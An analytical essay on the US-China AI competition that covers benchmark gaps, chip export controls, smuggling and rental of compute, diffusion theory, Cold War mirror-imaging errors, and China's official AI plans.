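The choice of benchmarks matters even more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 was level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI fixed its own list of tests in advance, and some of them were not public. V4 tied with GPT-5.5 at 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data.

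The sharpest disagreement was over Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model at its release. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also beat both in tests of building web pages and other interfaces, and Axios (2026) titled its article *China just erased America's AI lead*. A week later, a joint evaluation by British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found K3 much weaker at hacking. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so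 about 20 times.

Hacking is only one skill, so these results don't refute Moonshot's. They may be a sign of distillation, since a distilled model can do well on the kinds of task its developer copied from another model and poorly on others. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says the hacking results support the charge. But Moonshot may just have trained K3 less on hacking. If the charge is true, a short lag on benchmarks partly measures how quickly Chinese companies can copy American models, and the lag could grow if American companies found a way to stop them.

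Published estimates of the lag also cover only models that the public can use. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so measuring from the announcement adds four months to China's lag behind that model. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but we cannot tell from the published tests which country holds back more.

The percentage gap between models' test scores is a poor substitute for a gap measured in months, because a model can be 3 per cent behind on a test and still need many months to catch up. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October.

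The answer also depends on who released a model last. In January the best Chinese model was four points behind the best American one on Artificial Analysis's index, and by December it was 18 points behind. Some of the change came from a new version of the index, which gave 60 per cent of the weight to non-public questions and more weight to long, complex tasks. But Huxiu found that the best American score rose seven points in just over a month while the best Chinese score rose one, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. That six-point increase is real, although a strong Chinese release could reverse some of it.

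### What do the export controls restrict?

Since October 2022 companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and until January 2026 the US government's default was generally to refuse one. Washington wanted to keep China from getting the hardware for advanced AI, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI rather than semiconductors. In November 2023 the government extended the licence requirement to shipments to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

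The Trump administration loosened this system in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, a late Biden-era rule on chip sales around the world. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this created an opening for Chinese companies to obtain chips outside China, and that it is unclear how many they obtained. The Commerce Department closed the opening a year later, in guidance of 31 May 2026. It confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, though they could keep using the chips they already had, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

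In December 2025 Trump announced a larger change, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, began to judge applications for these sales case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, the buyer must screen its own customers, and the sale must not reduce supplies for Americans. According to Compute Law Blog, the chips must score below 21,000 on the government's measure of processing performance, and their memory must transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials still refuse most applications for faster chips.

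By November 2026 the department had approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). An H200 does about as many calculations a second as an H100. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would provide more compute than the 907,000 Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March. But the approved chips may not all be delivered, because Beijing wants Chinese labs to buy Chinese chips, and Hart reports that some buyers avoid American ones even when they could get a licence.

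### Smuggled chips, rented chips and Huawei's chips

Chinese companies also get American compute without a licence. ChinaTechNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, around a third of the country's AI compute. Other companies rent compute. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access supplies a quarter of China's compute. These shares come from separate counts, so adding them would be risky. The rental figure is especially uncertain because, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out, cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

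Renting was growing quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China Gets Round US Sanctions through the Cloud") gives a forecast, made before the latest restrictions, that rented capacity would rise from one million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In November the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send top chips to foreign data centres that serve large Chinese clients. The rule covers the sale of the chips, not their rental. In January the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to control rental, but the Senate has not passed it.

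Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. The 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's newer B300 does about two and a half times the work of an H100. Ascend chips are more useful for running finished models than for training new ones. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia.

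Software is one reason Chinese labs still prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects this shortage to ease by 2028 as Chinese factories make more memory, but by then Huawei's slower chips will hold it back. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory that year, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

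### Have the controls slowed China?

US export controls have clearly limited how much compute China has. Chinese labs have good engineers and plenty of electricity, yet they pay smugglers for chips and train their models abroad. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased its production a hundredfold by 2027. It also estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. These estimates support keeping the controls, but they also show that one change in licensing could undo much of their effect.

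There is much less evidence that the controls have made Chinese models fall further behind. The lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, and on some measures it then shrank. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a British government finding that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind in early 2026. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, though Huawei has an interest in saying so.

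But a steady lag does not show that the controls failed, because China might have caught up if it could have bought as many chips as it wanted. The controls were also never properly tested, since a third of China's compute may have been smuggled Nvidia hardware.

The gap widened again in late 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests a lag of up to nine months and blames the export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. November's rental rule came too late to have caused the wider gap, because labs take months to train a model. The older restrictions could have caused it, and so could faster American research. If the lag continues to grow through 2027 while smuggling and renting fall, the case for the controls will be much stronger.

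### Does invention matter more than diffusion?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that benefits most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it best through its economy, even if another country invented it. The benefits take decades to arrive because thousands of companies have to reorganise their work around the technology. That requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to new uses, not just a few brilliant laboratories.

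Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Ding gives iron machinery more weight in Britain's rise than the cotton mills that many accounts credit. The machinery spread through many trades because Britain had plenty of skilled mechanics, though France had better scientific schools. In the second, in the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. American manufacturers had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a broad system of engineering education. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding's explanation is that Americans used computers in more of their economy.

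The three cases show that a country can lead the most exciting industry of its time without becoming the leading economy. On this view, a seven-month lag in models is almost irrelevant to a process that takes thirty years. But three cases are too few to establish a law, and historians can dispute which technology mattered most in each.

People who expect recursive self-improvement reply that a steam engine could not design a better steam engine. If AI can improve itself, they argue, an early lead in invention will compound before the slower process of diffusion has time to matter. Faster progress would also make the same lag in months a larger gap in capability. A follower seven months behind has about two-thirds of the leader's capability if AI capability doubles every year, but less than a tenth if it doubles every two months.

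Some evidence suggests that this has begun. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its model Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. At OpenAI, the average researcher's daily use of AI labour rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days. TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Models Ahead Again?") describes recursive self-improvement as a new stage of the competition and concludes that China needs its own self-contained research system. Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls, argues that the United States could lock in its lead by 2028.

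But more AI labour does not guarantee proportionally faster progress, because of the limits Arbel and Tokson identify, such as diminishing returns and scarce hardware. The argument that a lead compounds is therefore strongest when the leader also has more compute, as the United States does.

People who expect a lead in models to compound will look at the table's rows on models, compute, data centres and chips, and conclude that the United States is ahead. Those who accept Ding's theory will look at use, where robots, cheap electricity and free models seem to favour China. Beijing's AI Plus programme also explicitly aims to spread the use of AI. Many American commentators have concluded that China is winning by this measure.

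### Is China ahead in diffusion?

The surveys do not show a clear Chinese lead. In July 2024 the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes found that 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones. But a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. McKinsey found almost no difference eight months later. Microsoft estimated that in November 2025 a much larger share of working-age people used AI in the United States than in China, although China's larger population gave it about 2.6 times as many users. The surveys measure different things, and some count a company as a user if it has only tried a chatbot.

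The robot figures are more impressive, but many factory robots repeat fixed movements and use little or no AI. They do give China places to install embodied AI once it works well. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, describes a survey that found China strong in physical uses of AI. Electricity is also only a potential advantage while chips are scarce. According to ARI's *The Weakest Link*, American data centres used between 184 and 231 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with 140 in China, even though China generates more than twice as much electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think the power could help China narrow the gap, and it would matter more if Huawei could make enough chips to use it.

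Open-weight models help AI spread in both countries. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, so some American adoption depends on Chinese invention. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services help these models spread. Low prices helped too, but that advantage has weakened. In Artificial Analysis's December tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 a task, while GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, cost $5.08 and scored 15 points lower.

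China also lacks some of what Ding considers necessary for diffusion. CSIS points out that Chinese companies have been slow to adopt cloud computing, which is how most businesses would access AI. Ding has also written of China's "diffusion deficit", a tendency to be better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Widespread use also requires compute, since every task a model performs takes chip time. For this reason, Lennart Heim predicted in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Chinese models would match American ones but that America's larger stock of chips would still allow it to use AI more widely.

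## What is mirror-imaging, and what mistakes has it caused?

Which of these measures matters most to Beijing depends on what Chinese leaders want from AI. Americans have limited evidence about that, which makes mirror-imaging tempting. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA veteran Richards Heuer defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. A typical sign is a sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government". Heuer accepts that analysts sometimes have nothing better to go on, but warns them not to put much confidence in the result.

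The political scientist Robert Jervis described a related mistake in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Leaders who know they mean no harm tend to assume their rivals know it too. When a rival then arms itself, they see no innocent reason for it and conclude the rival must be hostile.

### Goals, beliefs and decisions

Mirror-imaging can involve three different errors: wrongly assuming that a rival shares one's own goals, beliefs about the world, or way of making decisions.

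Heuer gives an example of misjudging another country's goals. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed it because they thought South Africa had no enemy it could usefully use a nuclear weapon against. The South African government saw its interests differently and went on to build six nuclear weapons.

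A rival can also share a goal but disagree about the facts. For example, two governments may both want to avoid a war but have different ideas about what would start one. Mistakes about how a rival makes decisions are harder to notice. An analyst may picture a single leadership weighing pros and cons when the decision actually came from a bargain between ministries, a shaky coalition or pressure from a powerful industry.

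An American who expects China to race for AGI could be wrong because Chinese leaders do not want it, because they doubt anyone can build it soon, or because they cannot get companies and local governments to work towards it. Each of these errors takes different evidence to correct.

### Bronfenbrenner's "mirror image"

Mirror-imaging is easy to confuse with the "mirror image" that the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner described in 1961. Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, visited the Soviet Union and found the Russians' distorted picture of Americans "curiously similar" to the Americans' picture of Russians (Abbe, *Perceiving a Competitor*, US Army War College monograph, 2026). Each side thought that the other was aggressive and that its own actions were defensive. Bronfenbrenner warned that such beliefs could be self-fulfilling.

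He also told a story about an American classroom, which Residua's *Young Trees* (1983) reprints. A child asked why the Russians had trees along a road. One pupil suggested that the trees stopped people from seeing what was going on beyond the road, and another suggested that planting them made work for prisoners. The children said that American roads had trees for shade and to keep the dust down.

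The children assumed that Russians had different motives from Americans, even for planting trees, so they were not mirror-imaging. An analyst who mirror-images assumes that the motives are the same. Writers sometimes use one term for both. Abbe, for instance, applies "mirror imaging" to the way the United States and China each call the other expansionist and escalatory, which is the phenomenon Bronfenbrenner described.

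An American official could make both mistakes at once, by believing that China's government is uniquely aggressive and assuming that it shares the American idea that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest. The mistakes would reinforce each other, because the official would think a hostile rival has a reason to hurry that it may not have.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba

On 19 September 1962, the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, which concluded that the Soviet Union was sending so many weapons to Cuba mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. The agencies considered whether Moscow might also send medium-range nuclear missiles, which they recognised would give it a considerable military advantage. But they judged that this would be incompatible with Soviet practice and would require Moscow to accept far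 more risk than it had before. The missiles had already reached Cuba, about five weeks before the Americans discovered them in mid-October, according to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*.

Sherman Kent ran the CIA board that produced the estimate, and he defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). His analysts had looked at how cautiously Soviet leaders behaved in earlier crises. They had also assumed that Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Castro and so would expect a forceful response. Kent denied they had ignored evidence. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports, among more than a thousand pieces of information, that might have related to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have "stopped the clock", but none had arrived by 19 September.

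Kent was irritated by critics who told him that he should have thought like the Russians. He considered this as obvious as recommending "wheat flour" to a pastry cook. His own explanation was that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

In *The Perils of Analysis*, written for the CIA's journal, Michael Douglas Smith (2007) finds Kent's defence unconvincing. He writes that the analysts pictured a Soviet leader as "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. Nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone tested this assumption. John McCone, the CIA's director, had been predicting since August that there would be missiles in Cuba, and Kent was among those who disagreed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did fear an American invasion of Cuba. He calculated that the United States would not dare to act against the missiles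 once they were working.

Garthoff, a historian who had worked on Soviet affairs in the US government, blames "a lack of estimative empathy". He thinks American intelligence failed to appreciate how strongly Moscow wanted to defend Cuba and deter an attack. This is a little hard on the analysts, who named the defence of Cuba as the main purpose of the shipments but did not see that Khrushchev might think nuclear missiles were a good way to achieve it. They mainly misjudged Moscow's beliefs, assuming that it expected the same American reaction as they did.

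Mirror-imaging therefore explains part of the failure. The analysts' other main argument, that a government with a record of caution would probably stay cautious, came from Soviet history rather than American habits, and it was reasonable but wrong. The Soviets also worked hard to hide the operation, restricting the planning to people who needed to know (Heitchue, 2022). Kent was right that Khrushchev had misjudged the Americans, since Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles within two weeks of their discovery. But a government's mistakes can be predictable, as McCone showed by predicting this one.

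### India's nuclear tests

American intelligence agencies did not predict the series of nuclear tests that India began on 11 May 1998. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, had come to power in March after promising in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". The CIA's director asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah presented his findings at a press conference, and the Federation of American Scientists (1998) published the transcript.

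Jeremiah said that officials and analysts had an "everybody thinks like us" mindset. They assumed that Indian politicians, like Western ones, might not keep their manifesto promises once in office. They also could not see why India would give up economic benefits by testing. He thought they should have asked what India's security needs and national pride might lead it to do. The BJP's previous government had lasted only 13 days, which gave the party a reason to act quickly this time.

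The manifesto was public, so this was a clear case of discounting evidence. But there was also evidence against a test. Best (1998) shows in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, that Indian leaders told American officials they were unlikely to do anything hasty and were reviewing their whole security policy. India had also come close to testing several times and pulled back, in 1995 because of American pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. An analyst who knew this history had some reason to expect another false alarm.

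The American protest in 1995 probably taught the Indians what US satellites could detect. In 1998 they hid their preparations better and told only a small circle of ministers and officials. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Robert Clark, 2021) treats the episode as a success for Indian intelligence. The Americans were also short of staff, with only one analyst regularly working on the problem. When Jeremiah put ten on it for five days after the tests, they found signs that something might have been going on.

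A reporter asked Jeremiah how much of this was an American failure and how much was Indian secrecy. "About equal," he said. The mindset made the secrecy more effective, because officials who did not expect a test had little reason to move satellites and analysts from other work to look for one. Mirror-imaging explains why Washington did not watch India more closely after the election, but we can't tell whether closer watching would have uncovered the preparations. Jeremiah did not think a warning would have let the United States stop the tests.

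### Did Soviet leaders accept mutual assured destruction?

Two countries are in a state of mutual assured destruction when each could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. The term also names a doctrine, which holds that this situation keeps the peace and that neither side should try to escape it. Leaders can believe they are in this situation without accepting the doctrine, but Americans debating Soviet strategy often confused the two.

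In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, commissioned outside experts to challenge the intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group that examined Soviet aims, known as Team B. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), called mirror-imaging perhaps "the single gravest cause" of the agencies' misunderstanding. The report argued that analysts had relied on data from satellites and other technical systems, interpreted it using American ideas, and neglected what Soviet sources revealed about Soviet strategy. It claimed that because Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, they assumed the Soviets did too. An official memo on the charge, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, describes the alleged assumption as a belief that both leaderships were equally appalled by what a nuclear war would do.

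Team B concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Pipes made the same case publicly in a 1977 essay, arguing that Soviet strategists expected the better-prepared country to survive as a viable society.

Much of the later evidence comes from interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted with former Soviet officers and officials as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the contractor's study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. One general recalled a 1972 exercise at which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 per cent of their industry. When someone asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button as part of the exercise, he trembled and asked whether it was "definitely an exercise".

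The table compares the interviews with what Team B believed, and with what Team B accused the agencies of assuming.

| Question | The agencies' assumption, according to Team B | Team B's view | Soviet interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Moscow think it could win a nuclear war? | No | Yes | No. A Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that it could not win even by striking first |
| Did Moscow seek superiority? | It would have liked superiority but thought it unrealistic | Yes, in every kind of force | Yes, partly because it believed that the United States wanted to stay ahead |
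| Might Moscow strike first? | It wanted mainly to deter an attack | Yes, if war seemed imminent | It kept the option until 1980, for use if NATO was preparing to attack |
| What drove the build-up? | American programmes | A drive for global dominance | Fear of the United States, and an arms industry that built more than the armed forces requested |

The agencies were right about the most important Soviet belief, which was that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. By the late 1960s, Soviet leaders also accepted that nuclear weapons were useful as a deterrent, but they did not accept the American doctrine that each side should be content with enough weapons to retaliate. Mirror-imaging may have led Americans to expect that people who feared nuclear war would stop building missiles. It was most dangerous when applied to pre-emption, which means attacking an enemy that seems about to attack.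 American officials came to think a Soviet pre-emptive attack was unlikely, so in a crisis they might have provoked one.

The interviews have weaknesses, since memories fade and former officers had reasons to describe their plans as defensive. Andrew Marshall, who sponsored the study at the Pentagon, was not entirely persuaded that the arms industry had so much influence. But the officers admitted to seeking superiority and preparing for pre-emption, which makes it harder to dismiss their testimony as an attempt to look harmless.

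### The error of exaggerating difference

Team B was right that mirror-imaging was a real problem, but it then made the opposite mistake, which is sometimes called exoticism. It assumed that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war in a fundamentally different way from Americans, when the difference was much smaller.

The Soviets looked stranger than they might have partly because Team B compared their preparations for war with American theories of deterrence instead of American war plans. In *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, a defence of the exercise ten years later, Pipes described mutual assured destruction as the doctrine that had dominated American policy since the late 1950s. But American war plans did not follow it closely. As Burr and Savranskaya point out, the plans consistently included an option to attack Soviet forces first if intelligence showed that a Soviet strike was coming.

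Team B's theory was also hard to disprove. Team B accepted that Moscow was habitually cautious, but attributed this to the balance of power and predicted that Moscow would become less cautious as the balance shifted in its favour. Team B could therefore treat bold Soviet behaviour as confirmation without counting restraint as evidence against the theory. Weak states do sometimes wait to act until they are strong, so the prediction was not absurd, but Team B needed evidence that would distinguish a patient aggressor from a government that was simply afraid of war.

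It did not help that, as Team B's report openly states, organisers picked people who already took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat and gave them twelve weeks or less to do the work. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, found that Team B had made some valid criticisms but represented only one segment of opinion. Garthoff was harsher. In a passage quoted by the encyclopedia article *Team B*, he later wrote that "virtually all" of its criticisms had proved wrong. That goes a little too far if it includes the claim that Moscow wanted superiority, because the interviews support that claim.

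Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that mirror-imaging and the other faults Team B identified continue to distort American assessments of adversaries. This could be true even though Team B's own picture of the Soviet Union was badly wrong.

Mirror-imaging can also make analysts worry too much, because some of the differences they overlook make a rival less dangerous. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) argues that the Kremlin put the regime's survival above everything else, so it kept its nuclear strike forces less ready than American ones. The Soviet navy was also more defensive than American analysts assumed.

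### Can culture explain a rival's strategy?

Ken Booth, a British scholar of international politics, gave the best-known general account of the first error in *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979). He used "ethnocentrism" in three senses: a belief that one's own group is central and superior, the habit of applying one's own frame of reference to other people, and an inability to see the world as another nation sees it. Mirror-imaging is closest to the second sense. A strategist can make that mistake without feeling superior to anyone, and so may not notice it.

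One response to mirror-imaging is to study a country's strategic culture, the beliefs and habits about using force that its leaders and officers share. Jack Snyder introduced the term in a 1977 RAND study that questioned whether Soviet leaders would follow American ideas about keeping a nuclear war limited. In the later interviews, Soviet officers doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited for long, which supports him. American plans that depended on Soviet restraint would therefore have been very risky. Snyder's claim was narrower than Team B's, because it concerned one difference between Soviet and American military thinking.

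The usual objection to strategic culture is that it easily turns into stereotype. Team B came close to this when it attributed Moscow's "unusual reliance on coercion" partly to Russian history. The reasoning can also be circular, because a culture inferred from a country's behaviour cannot then explain that same behaviour.

Many writers have often made such generalisations about China, describing its traditional strategy as defensive and reluctant to use force. Alastair Iain Johnston tested this idea in *Cultural Realism* (1995) by studying Chinese military classics and the Ming dynasty's policy towards the Mongols. He found that Ming officials generally preferred to attack when they thought they were strong enough. His findings do not show what today's leaders want, but they are a good reason not to infer Chinese policy from a few lines of Confucius or Sun Tzu.

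Psychology offers better data, but the data are still far from predicting what a government will do. Abbe reviews experiments in which Americans tended to explain a person's behaviour by their character, while East Asians considered a wider range of causes. Other experiments found similar biases in both groups. These are average differences between groups, so an analyst predicting what a particular official will do needs evidence about that official.

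Even people who know a rival's ideas from the inside can overestimate how much those ideas influence the rival. Kent describes an intelligence service that hired former Communists to play the part of the Kremlin's staff. They soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" to Soviet problems, but Kent wrote that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev would have considered them.

### A checklist

Inferring that a rival is like oneself is reasonable when evidence supports it. These questions help to distinguish that inference from mirror-imaging, also called projection, and from exoticism.

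| Question | Justified inference | Projection | Exoticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What supports the judgement? | Evidence that the rival faces the same pressure and responds to it | What one's own side would do | The rival's doctrine, history or supposed character |
| What happens to contrary evidence? | The analyst changes the judgement | The analyst dismisses it as rhetoric or irrationality | The analyst dismisses it as a tactic or disguise |
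| What is a useful test? | Look for the rival's internal studies, spending and past choices | Make the argument again without mentioning one's own side | Judge one's own side by the same kind of evidence |
| Example | Soviet leaders also feared nuclear war | The BJP would not carry out its manifesto | Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war |

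## What does China's leadership want from AI?

Outsiders cannot read the Politburo's internal studies, so most of the evidence about what China's leaders want comes from their published plans and speeches. These are partly propaganda, but their most important readers are Chinese officials, who study them to learn which projects will bring money and promotion. False priorities would misdirect the bureaucracy. The documents are therefore fairly good evidence of what Beijing wants officials to do, and weaker evidence of its military plans or private fears.

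### The plans and their targets

China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. *Full Translation* (2017), by the translation project DigiChina, shows that the plan was partly a response to other countries. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition", said the major developed countries were already making it a national strategy, and set out to "build China's first-mover advantage". The council also admitted that China was behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

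The AI Plus (人工智能+) policy, which the State Council (2025) released on 26 August 2025, is mostly about using AI. It covers science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

On 12 March 2026, China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the whole economy from 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. But none of the plan's 20 main indicators measures AI. The indicators, listed in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, include life expectancy, forest cover and grain. The closest to AI is the share of the economy that comes from core digital industries.

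| Date | Goal | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI in step with the most advanced countries; core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | 2017 plan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and uses at a world-leading level; core AI industry above 400 billion yuan | 2017 plan |
| 2027 | Smart devices and AI agents above 70% "penetration" | AI Plus |
| 2030 | "World's primary AI innovation center"; core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan | 2017 plan |
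| 2030 | Smart devices and AI agents above 90% | AI Plus |
| 2030 | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP, up from 10.5% | Five-Year Plan |
| 2035 | An "intelligent economy and smart society" | AI Plus |
| 2035 | GDP per person at double its 2020 level | Five-Year Plan |

The leadership's best-known AI goal is for China to be 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. DigiChina translates this as "the world's primary AI innovation center", but 主要 can also mean "major" and Chinese has no word for "the", so the State Council may have meant one of several leading centres. The goal is ambitious on either reading, because the State Council also wanted Chinese theories, technologies and applications to reach "world-leading levels" by the same year.

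The 70 per cent target is harder to interpret. It applies to "new generation smart terminal devices" (智能终端) and to agents (智能体), which are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an otherwise useful essay in American Affairs, wrongly applies it to the integration of AI with the six fields. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, points out that Beijing has not explained how to measure the target. The State Council lists AI phones, computers and connected cars among the smart devices, so China could make a good deal of progress towards the target simply because people replace old phones.

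### The problems behind the plans

The Five-Year Plan describes demand as "sluggish", calls the mismatch between strong supply and weak demand "acute", and warns about property and local government debt. It still aims for labour productivity to grow faster than GDP. It says AI should make factories, farms and offices more productive, and also give people new things to buy, such as household robots and AI companions. Officials call the growth they want "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), meaning growth from new technology rather than from more labour and construction.

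China's population is ageing, a problem the State Council had already linked to AI in 2017. AI Plus calls for agents to fill jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and for AI to help care for old people. The Five-Year Plan adds robots and other embodied AI. But the leadership also worries about employment, and the plan aims to keep urban unemployment below 5.5 per cent. Robots can ease the shortage of carers, but software that replaces young office workers adds to unemployment. The State Council plans to retrain workers and steer investment towards fields that create jobs, though this may not be enough if AI spreads as fast as the council hopes.

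Beijing has more to build on in manufacturing than in any other part of the economy. Its planners want advanced manufacturing to remain the backbone of Chinese industry, and they want companies to use AI at every stage from design to production. This is one reason they are interested in robots, which China already makes and uses in large numbers.

China's leaders treat technological self-reliance as a goal in its own right. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to build "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) AI hardware and software, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In practice this means that no foreign government could cut China off. The planners promise "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. Xi praised China's progress in AI and chips in his New Year's Eve speech, according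 to Fortune's *Xi touts China's AI, chip wins in triumphant New Year's speech* (2025). The State Council was worried about China's weakness in chips five years before the American export controls, which made the problem far more urgent. Paul Triolo, who has followed Chinese AI policy since the 2017 plan, finds the new Five-Year Plan "sharper" and "more security-driven" than the last one, which Beijing wrote before most of the restrictions.

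The party also wants AI to help it keep political control. In 2017 the State Council hoped that AI would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability. Under AI Plus, it wants to use AI for public security warnings and for "precise identification of information" online. In November 2025 Xi told the Politburo that online platforms should become "spreaders of positive energy" (正能量), the party's phrase for uplifting content that suits the official line. CSET, which translated Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), infers that Xi sees AI more as a help to censorship than a threat to it.

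Beijing has military uses for AI in mind, although they are almost absent from AI Plus. The State Council listed national defence among its aims for AI in 2017. According to the defence publisher Janes, the Five-Year Plan emphasises AI and unmanned systems as part of a move towards "intelligentised" warfare.

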